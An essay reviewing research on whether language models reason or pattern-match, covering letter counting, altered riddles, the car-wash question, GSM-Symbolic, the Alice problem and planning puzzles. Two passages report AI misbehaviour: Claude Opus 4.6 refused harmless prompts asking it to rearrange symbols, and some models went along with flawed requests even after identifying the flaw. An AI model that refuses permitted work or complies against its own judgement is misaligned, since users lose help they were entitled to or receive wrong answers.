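Defenders of the models attribute the error to how models perceive text. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that a model has one encoding for "the" and does not know about T, H and E. On this view, a chatbot that miscounts r's shows no more weakness in logic than a color-blind person who fails a color test. The results on random strings support this, because the same models do better when tokenization obscures fewer letters.

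Skeptics reply that the models often fail even when the letters are in view, and that tokenization can't explain those errors. In 2024, ChatGPT rejected the right count after the user had spelled out the word, and voice mode miscounted "seventeen" right after spelling it. The user who argued with GPT-5 about "blueberry" also typed the word in different ways, some of which put single letters in separate tokens, and still got three.

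Reasoning models can fail in a subtler way, by not using a reliable method available to them. In the "blueberry" trials, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote in its working that the answer was likely one, considered adding an explanation, and decided to just answer. A person who had only heard a long word would probably spell it out before counting its letters, and would at least know that a quick answer was a guess. Longer working doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *SyntaxBench*, with four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B was right about whether a string was a palindrome 95.2 percent of the time without thinking and 88.6 percent with it.

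The defenders are right that instant answers show little beyond how the text was encoded. Failures that occur after a model has spelled out the word do count against it, because they show that models don't reliably choose a method that works. This supports Marcus's complaint about reliability much better than the claim that language models can't follow a rule. Claude Sonnet 4 followed one correctly when it marked off "blueberry" letter by letter.

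Another error skeptics often cited in 2024 was that many chatbots said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Tokenization explains this less well than it explains miscounted letters, because the digits and the decimal point all reach the model. The tokenizer does often turn "11" into one token, which can encourage a comparison of 11 with 9, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered sections. The models were probably applying that convention to decimals, a mistake that is easy to avoid by writing 9.9 as 9.90. There seems to be no published test of 2026 models on a large set of such pairs, so it isn't clear whether newer models have learned to compare decimals reliably or only to answer this question.

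## Famous puzzles with one detail changed

When a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, it is probably applying a familiar pattern where it doesn't belong. Skeptics have found the same kind of error with riddles. When they take a puzzle that appears all over the web and change one detail so that the usual answer is wrong, models often give that answer anyway.

### A farmer, a goat and a boat

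In the original river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. He takes the goat over and returns alone, takes the wolf over and brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over and returns alone, and then takes the goat over again.

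Suppose a user asks how a farmer and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds one person and one animal. They can get in and cross together. A model that falls back on the standard solution also starts by taking the goat across, which already solves the puzzle. But it then sends the farmer back alone, although he has nothing left to fetch, and may mention a wolf or a cabbage that the user never did. The answer reads well because each step would make sense in the original puzzle, but the model hasn't checked whether the farmer and the goat have already arrived.

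Models likely make this error because the seven-crossing solution nearly always follows a farmer, a goat and a boat in their training text. That solution is therefore a very probable continuation even when the question has changed.

In 2024, the statistician Colin Fraser collected many examples of models failing on famous puzzles with one detail changed. In May of that year, Sean Williams and James Huckle published *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, credit it with showing that models easily go wrong on altered puzzles, but not with explaining why. *Easy Problems* appeared four months before the first reasoning model, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

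### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues at Arizona State University started with 25 riddles and logic puzzles. They took some from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brainteasers, and edited others that ChatGPT had generated. They then wrote 149 variants by hand, changing a condition or a number so that the right answer changed too. They call it "phantom recall" when a model confidently repeats a memorized solution that no longer fits.

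The study tested six commercial models and five open ones. Its abstract describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near perfect, but no model solved as many as 60 percent of the variants.

| Model | Variants solved, out of 149 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
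| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 (open) | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (open) | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |
| InternLM (open) | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 33 | 22.1% |

The commercial versions came out between October 2024 and May 2025, so all are at least a year older than today's frontier models. No one seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026.

Long reasoning helped a lot. Of the variants tested, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed, and both failed on 57. But general ability doesn't explain the whole ranking, because Qwen 2.5, with only seven billion parameters, did much better than GPT-4o. Perhaps a small model memorizes the famous solutions less exactly and is less likely to repeat them, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

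The abstract also claims that models do significantly worse than people on the variants. But in the paper's human evaluation, three people graded the models' answers, which doesn't show how many of the puzzles people would solve.

Some of the variants are not obviously easy either. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog reaches him without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The stock answer is that the river is frozen. The hot day rules this out, and the other option in the multiple-choice version is that the dog is bald. Many people would miss that or object to it. A model that answers that the river is frozen has still ignored the weather, but the question is not one that any child would get right.

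### The car-wash question

The rule of thumb that people should walk short distances misleads models when they are asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The rule doesn't apply because the car has to be there too, which the question leaves unstated. This question is not a variation on a famous puzzle. According to *The Model Says Walk*, it spread after a Mastodon post on February 15, 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking.

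Wunderlich published his test of 53 models four days later. Five chose driving in all ten attempts: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and much smaller model. Another 15 sometimes chose it. The other 33 never did, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, although the older GPT-5 was usually right.

Some models chose driving for bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar answered that driving was cleaner because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It gave much the same argument when it later chose walking ten times in a row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the user might need the car there for an automatic wash, but still recommended walking.

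Wunderlich writes that 48 of the 53 models did worse than people, 71.5 percent of whom chose driving, but his own scores show seven models doing better and 46 doing worse. He also used only one wording of the question, so academic tests are a better guide to what causes the failure.

For seven open models, *The Model Says Walk* measured how probable "walk" and "drive" were as an immediate answer, with no reasoning beforehand. The score is

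s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

so a positive score favors walking and a negative one favors driving. When the car wash was 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question. The lowest average score among those six was 2.2, which makes walking about nine times as probable as driving.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model that accounts for where the car has to be should favor driving at every distance. Instead, the scores fell with distance much as they did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. Mentioning a car wash only shifted all the scores toward driving by a roughly constant amount. The six models switched from walking to driving at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. So when one of them correctly recommends driving to a car wash 5 kilometers away,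 the main reason may be that 5 kilometers is a long walk.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving at every distance. But it only weakly favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small shift toward driving was enough for the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for reasoning with each answer, it was right once in ten attempts.

### Removing the hidden requirement

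*The Model Says Walk* tests whether models answer correctly only because they habitually choose the more cautious option. It uses CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. The researchers kept only pairs for which at least four of five trained raters agreed on each answer.

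Ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, answered every question seven times. The main result is the difference between two rates:

S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often a model chooses the option that meets the requirement (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses the same option after the edit removes the requirement. A perfect model would have an S of 1, while a model that always chooses driving would have an S of 0, even though it gets every question with a hidden requirement right.

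| Model | p(A), requirement applies | p(R), requirement removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 answered every question with a hidden requirement correctly, but in 18 percent of trials it acted on a requirement that wasn't there. A test with only hidden-requirement questions would have missed this error. The raters' score is inflated because the researchers chose the questions based on the raters' agreement. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched that score.

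For most kinds of requirement, the models' main mistake was applying the requirement when it wasn't there. But they still often missed requirements that an object be in a certain place, as in the car-wash question. When that kind of requirement applied, they chose the right option 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 chose it only 47 percent of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving 46 percent of the time on average.

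This evidence that the failure lasted into mid-2026 is much better than the viral question. It also shows that the failure had become narrow, since the strongest models almost never missed a hidden requirement and most of the remaining misses involved one kind of requirement.

Wu and colleagues found that models usually had the relevant knowledge. When a model had wrongly gone along with a request, the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the fact itself, and the model could often supply it. GLM-5.1 went along with the plan 86.2 percent of the time even when it had explicitly identified a problem with it, and Kimi-K2 did so 81.8 percent of the time. Models made this mistake more often when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

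Wu and colleagues also report that a short added instruction removes much of the problem. *The Model Says Walk* gives reason to doubt this. It tested three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a clear gain, of 0.04 in S. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more likely to apply requirements that the problem didn't have. Wu and colleagues' test contains only impossible requests, so an instruction that simply made models more suspicious would raise the score, and the test couldn't show whether the models had also begun to reject sensible requests.

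There is little evidence on newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, but that was a single answer. Nobody seems to have published repeated trials of the car-wash question on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude Fable models. The original question may be in the models' training data, so new pairs like those in CORE-100 would be a better test.

### SimpleBench and the models of late 2026

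Much newer models have been scored on trick questions in general. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, including questions whose wording invites a wrong answer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SimpleBench* page that the test has 213 questions with six options each, and that a model's score is its average over five runs.

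SimpleBench scores have risen quickly. The leaderboard in *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives GPT-4o 17.8 percent, barely above the 16.7 percent expected from guessing, and o1-preview 41.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4 percent by November 2025. In June 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.9 percent, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6 percent.

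The newest figures come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the web browser company Tabbit. It recorded the leaderboard on September 8, 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6. Tabbit marks the page as unverified because it couldn't recheck the original source, but its figure for Fable 5 matches Doroshenko's.

If these figures are right, the best models have caught up with the human baseline of 83.7 percent. The figures don't show that the models have overtaken people, because the baseline comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance alone could move the average by about five points in either direction, even if all nine people were equally good at the test.

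The test's standard prompt also helps models by telling them to think step by step and choose the most realistic answer, which discourages them from treating a question as a textbook exercise. Ordinary users don't add these instructions to everyday questions.

Still, the rise from guessing to about the human average in two years is a much broader improvement than a fix to one viral example. But SimpleBench mixes trick questions with other kinds, so its scores can't show how often models still give the stock answer to an altered riddle. Misguided Attention, a public collection of altered puzzles and thought experiments, would test this more directly, but there seem to be no published results on it for models from the second half of 2026.

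### Recall, or a guess that the user made a mistake?

Skeptics say a model gives the seven-crossing answer to the farmer with only a goat because the remembered solution overrides the text. A more charitable explanation is that the model treats the missing wolf and cabbage as the user's mistake. A person who hears a famous riddle with a piece missing may well answer the version they know, too.

The charitable explanation, that models are guessing at typos, is more plausible when a detail is missing than when one has been added, since people often forget details. In one item from Misguided Attention, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling a lever would send it toward one living person. The word "dead" is unlikely to be a typing error. If models do as badly on added details as on missing ones, guessing at typos can't be the main cause, but none of the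 published scores here separate the two kinds of change.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested models on trivial versions of well-known mathematical and logic puzzles. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, even when they could solve problems that needed the same logic but had different descriptions. This is good evidence that the logic wasn't too hard for them. It doesn't show whether they were recalling the original solution or assuming the changed detail was a typo, because neither can happen when the puzzle's description is unfamiliar.

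Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came closer to a direct test, though their purpose was to reduce errors. They gave the five open models stricter instructions, including one not to make assumptions about missing information. A model that had been quietly correcting the user's mistakes should have stopped and improved a great deal. The gains were only 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, and the best model, Qwen, went from 49.7 to 56.4 percent. However, these models are small, and some of their failures may come from weak reasoning or from not following the instruction.

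The gap between o3 and GPT-4o also fits recall better than a considered judgment about what the user meant. Longer reasoning would give a model a chance to correct a recalled answer that didn't fit the question, but there would be little reason for it to remove a considered judgment so often. This evidence is only suggestive, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than the length of their reasoning.

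The models' explanations also count against the charitable account that they interpreted the changed detail as the user's mistake. Someone who suspects a slip will usually mention it ("I assume you meant to include the wolf"), but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe models that confidently gave the old solution or made up reasons for it that didn't fit the new puzzle. Even if a model did interpret the change as a mistake, it should have said so, because a user who meant the question literally would otherwise get a wrong answer with no warning.

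Recall is therefore the better explanation for most of the recorded failures, although these come mainly from models released before mid-2025. Researchers could test newer models by giving them each altered puzzle twice, once with a note that the wording is deliberate and complete and once without it. If a model had been treating the changes as typos, the note should remove nearly all of the errors, and any that remained would have to come from recall or weak reasoning. Researchers should also add the note to the unaltered puzzles, to check whether it makes the model reject familiar answers even when they are correct.

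## The same problem with different names and numbers

A model that gets an altered riddle wrong may have taken the change for the user's mistake. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by replacing only the names and numbers in a problem, keeping the steps and difficulty the same, and checking whether accuracy changes. A pupil who can work out what five notebooks cost Sofia can also work out what seven erasers cost Omar. A model that gets only the first one right has probably learned something about the wording of that problem instead of how to solve it.

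The test works only if the new version is as easy as the old one and the difference in scores is larger than chance would produce. Most of the argument over Apple's test, the best known of this kind, is about whether it met those conditions.

### Apple's templates

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Developers often use it to compare models, so some of its questions may be in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates to get around this.

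In a template, variables stand in for the names and numbers. Each variable has a range of allowed values, and conditions keep the question sensible, for example by ensuring that the answer is a whole number. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and reviewed ten versions of each template by hand. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight solved examples before every question.

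Scores varied by more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and by about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Most models did better on the 100 original questions than on the average new set. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference.

The researchers also wrote harder versions. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A third price of $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a further 25 percent discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the models.

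| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs do not reason logically and instead try to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data. But GPT-4o, the best ordinary chat model in the study, already lost only a tenth of a point in 2024 when the names and numbers changed. Adding clauses lowered scores much more, especially for small models. Those clauses also make the problems longer, which would make them harder for people too, so that column doesn't measure sensitivity to surface details.

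### How much of the spread is chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that much of the spread is what sampling would produce anyway. Phi-3.5-mini was right about 82 percent of the time on the new questions, but it wouldn't get exactly 82 right in every set of 100. If each answer is an independent draw with that chance of success, the standard deviation of the score is

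√(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 questions.

With 50 sets, the best and worst would then typically differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the 15 Apple found.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether each model really did worse on the new questions than on the originals. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Three did significantly worse, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better. Analyzing seven unrelated models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

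They also doubted that the new questions were as easy as the originals. In Apple's example template, about a child's toys, the total ranges from 100 to 500, although the original total is 62. Small models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1 percent of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6 percent with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template can't show how much of the overall drop came from arithmetic.

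Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later reran the test on the whole dataset with 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Apple had reported no significant increase in their range. Adjusting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that the models had learned patterns from their training data. All 20 models are open and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the strongest models have the same problem.

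In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumption that a reasoner is like a weighted coin. They give the example of a pupil who can do every grade-school problem and no high-school problems. On a test with ten of each, the pupil will score 50 percent every time. By the same logic, a model that truly understands a question and answers it correctly should also be right on every version that differs only in the names, but Gemma 2 9B got some of those versions wrong.

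This is a fair point about consistency, and the size of the spread partly supports it. Phi-3.5-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, much closer to the 3.8 expected from a weighted coin than to the zero expected from Apple's ideal reasoner. But this claim is weaker than the original paper's. It shows that small models are inconsistent on easy problems, but not whether they are copying solutions or applying a method carelessly. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people make careless mistakes too and say that the human error rate would be extremely small, but they did not measure it.

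### Five small kiwis

The largest drops came from a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

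Sampling can't explain these drops. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original questions. Most didn't improve even when the eight solved examples were other versions of the same question without the distracting detail.

A better objection is that some of the details are not clearly irrelevant. The kiwi question seems fair, since nobody leaves small kiwis out of a count. But another question is how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, and o1-preview and o1-mini answered $39 because they left out the donated items. "If" makes the donation sound like a condition, so a careful person might leave those items out too.

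*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so the author had Opus 4.6 write new distracting details for 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each detail was truly irrelevant and approved only 117. On those 117, the models lost between zero and two points, a drop that could be due to chance.

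This is strong evidence that ambiguous details caused much of the drop on the new questions. It isn't evidence that models improved between 2024 and 2026, because GPT-4o, the best non-reasoning model Apple tested, also had almost no drop on the approved questions. The filtering may also have made the test too easy. If models tend to mistake certain irrelevant details for relevant ones, a model acting as judge will probably label those details ambiguous and remove the questions that would expose the weakness. A second judge, Opus, kept 36 percent of the questions instead of 12 percent, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. This reduces the concern, but Opus might make the same mistakes, so human judges would be a better check.

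*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) compared irrelevant, distracting details with neutral filler clauses of the same length that contained the same number. The filler lowered scores by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they worked step by step. The distracting details lowered scores by about 1.5 times as much when models answered directly and twice as much when they worked step by step. Filler with no digits had no measurable effect. In this test, a stray number was therefore enough to cause some errors, and a meaning that suggested an operation caused about as many more when the models worked step by step.

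Newer models seem to ignore distractions better, at least in English. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) used the same 100 GSM8K questions that Apple had turned into templates. It found that only GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, collapsed when given irrelevant context. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, did not.

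The results in Bangla are worse. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of grade 6 to 8 school problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20 percent when the researchers added two irrelevant details. *DAGGER* (2026) found that reasoning models did much better than other models on Bangla problems with distractions, but still lost 14 to 20 points. The most harmful distractions were quantities that belonged to someone or something else in the problem. These tests can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the distractions. Gemini may be less reliable in Bangla, and the *BanglaMATH* problems are also harder than GSM8K's. But the failure matters in practice because people who write in Bangla will face the language and the distractions together.

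### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Researchers at the open-AI group LAION and the Jülich Supercomputing Center in Germany tested models with one problem instead of 100. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice and her M sisters. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, her brother has seven sisters, but a model that leaves out Alice will answer six. The researchers called this the Alice in Wonderland problem and published a first version of the study in 2024. The journal version is Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*.

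Every model answered each of four variants of the problem at least 30 times. The variants used different numbers, none above seven. Most models were right less than 40 percent of the time on average, and several never answered correctly. The best averages were 59 percent for GPT-4o, 51 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 48 percent for GPT-4.

GPT-4's average is misleading because its success rate was close to zero on one variant and close to 100 percent on another. The sampling objection to Apple's study doesn't work here. If a model gets a question right half the time, its success rate over 60 attempts has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain rates close to zero and 100 percent. The pattern held when the researchers changed the instructions, including when they told the model to think carefully.

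With some numbers, a wrong method could still give the right answer. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, a model that just repeats the number of brothers will correctly answer four. Nezhurina and colleagues read the weaker models' responses and corrected the scores for such lucky answers. They found that the stronger models' correct responses also contained correct reasoning.

They also checked whether the models lacked a more basic skill, using three control questions with the same opening sentence:

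- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had almost always failed the original question did well on all three, and the swings between variants mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires the model to count Alice as a girl. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them and handle the family relationships, but they didn't reliably reason from the brother's point of view.

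The main limitation, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, is the small number of variants. Four versions of a problem can show that a model swings from failure to success, but not how often this happens across ordinary problems. The researchers also point out that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did well on Apple's altered questions. A model can therefore be steady on 100 school problems and very unstable on one short family puzzle.

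### A model that passed, then failed

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. The model solved all four variants nearly every time, and did as well when Alice was renamed Bob. But its success rate collapsed on a version that mentioned both Alice and Bob, which nobody had published before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into the training data.

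The researchers tested whether a leak could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, mixed with general instructions. Before the training, the model almost never answered the original correctly. Afterwards, it was nearly always right on most of the variants and on the version with Bob, but still did badly on the version with both names.

The experiment shows that a leak would be enough to explain Claude's results, but it doesn't prove that one happened. The timing makes a leak somewhat less likely because the new puzzle had only about a month to get into the training data, though developers can add examples late in training. The new version may be harder in a way the researchers didn't intend. Other models' success rates also differed between the two versions, despite their very similar logic. Whatever the cause, swapping only the name did not reveal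 the failure.

### Reasoning models

To reduce the risk of leaks, Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on less familiar versions of the problem. One of these, AIW Friends, replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends and adds a statement that rules out other readings. The table compares the models' scores on AIW Friends with their scores on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems.

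| Model | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The model in the last row solved 94 percent of the competition problems but almost never solved the puzzle about friends. High scores on hard mathematics evidently don't guarantee that a model can do easy problems it hasn't seen before. It isn't clear why this model did so much worse than the one in the row above, which had learned from the same source.

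Reasoning did help. On average across AIW Friends and two harder versions, the largest conventional models scored well below 20 percent, while most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters scored between 30 and 60 percent. Leaks into training data probably don't explain the gain, because it appeared even in s1.1-32B, whose developers had added only a small amount of reasoning data unrelated to the Alice problem. DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied widely between variants. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent. The paper's main results describe their variation as weak, but its introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out leaks for these two, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

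All of these models date from early 2025 or before. There are no published results for the Alice problem on GPT-5, Gemini 3 or anything later, so it is unknown whether current models can solve it.

### Harder mathematics and newer models

GSM8K is now too easy to separate the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) altered the text of mathematics problems in 13 ways and compared models' scores on the original and altered versions. Scores fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for open models. All the models did fairly well on semantic substitutions, which seem to be the change closest to Apple's new names. The open models did worst on distorted word order and unusual text layouts. With the text arranged in vertical lines, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65 percent and that of Qwen3, an open model, to about 1 percent.

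People would also struggle to read a problem written that way, so this failure is better evidence of trouble reading unusual text than of weak mathematics. An average can also hide the cause of a drop. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent on this test, mostly because it refused prompts that asked it to rearrange symbols. A refusal fails the user, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

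*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a more ordinary change, typing errors. GPT-5.4 got about 91 percent of the clean questions right, but its thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 points when the errors were added. That was the largest loss among the leading commercial systems in the study, and more than the same model lost without thinking. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K questions. An error in a word problem can destroy information needed to solve it, so some of the loss may be unavoidable, but that wouldn't explain why the loss was larger with thinking.

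The gap between original and altered problems has narrowed, but by different amounts for different changes. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reviews earlier tests and notes that most of the large drops came from older or smaller models, and that the few newer models tested had smaller ones. With new names and numbers in English school problems, GPT-4o's gap was already close to zero in 2024, and nothing published since then suggests that the gap has reopened in the strongest models. With irrelevant details added, models do much better in the newest English tests than they did in Apple's, partly because the models improved and partly because some of the original drop probably came from ambiguous questions.

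Larger gaps remain in small open models, in Bangla and when the text has typing errors. *GSM-Plus-BN* (July 2026), a test in Bangla, found that models scored below 80 percent, even when they worked step by step, if the altered problem needed an extra operation or used decimals or fractions instead of whole numbers. Both changes make the arithmetic harder, so they are a less clean test than changing the names. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models had the smallest gaps in that test.

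The skeptics' strongest remaining case is the Alice problem, because its variants are about equally easy and the differences in accuracy between them are far too large to be luck. Its evidence is also the oldest. Someone could test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on it in an afternoon, using new families and numbers and 30 attempts at each variant, but no one appears to have done so.

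## Puzzles that need many steps

The Alice problem takes one short inference, but skeptics also cite puzzles that require dozens or hundreds of easy steps without a mistake. These puzzles test something different, because an error rate too small to notice on a short problem can cause failure on a long one.

If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting all L steps right is p^L. To move n discs to another peg in the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so L = 2ⁿ − 1. Seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. The table shows the chance of solving the puzzle at three levels of accuracy per move.

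| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that makes one error in 100 moves will usually solve a five-disc puzzle and almost never solve a ten-disc one, although its skill at single moves is the same. To solve ten discs half the time, it could make no more than about one error in 1,500 moves.

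*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without separate reasoning, made 22 correct moves on the seven-disc puzzle. On the 23rd it moved disc 5 to a peg that held the smaller disc 3, which the rules forbid. It continued to 63 moves, the right number for six discs, and then reported that it had finished.

### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Kambhampati's group has tested models on planning puzzles since 2022. In Blocksworld, the solver must restack blocks into a given arrangement and may pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The group's benchmark, PlanBench, includes 600 of these problems, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but renames the objects and actions.

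In September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with chat models and Fast Downward, a conventional planning program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with no worked example in the prompt. In the last column, the new names are random strings.

| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random names |
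|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6 | 19.1 | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The chat models failed almost all of the renamed problems. Even with a key for translating the new names back into the old ones, GPT-4 solved only 10 percent. A person with the key could translate the problem and solve the familiar version.

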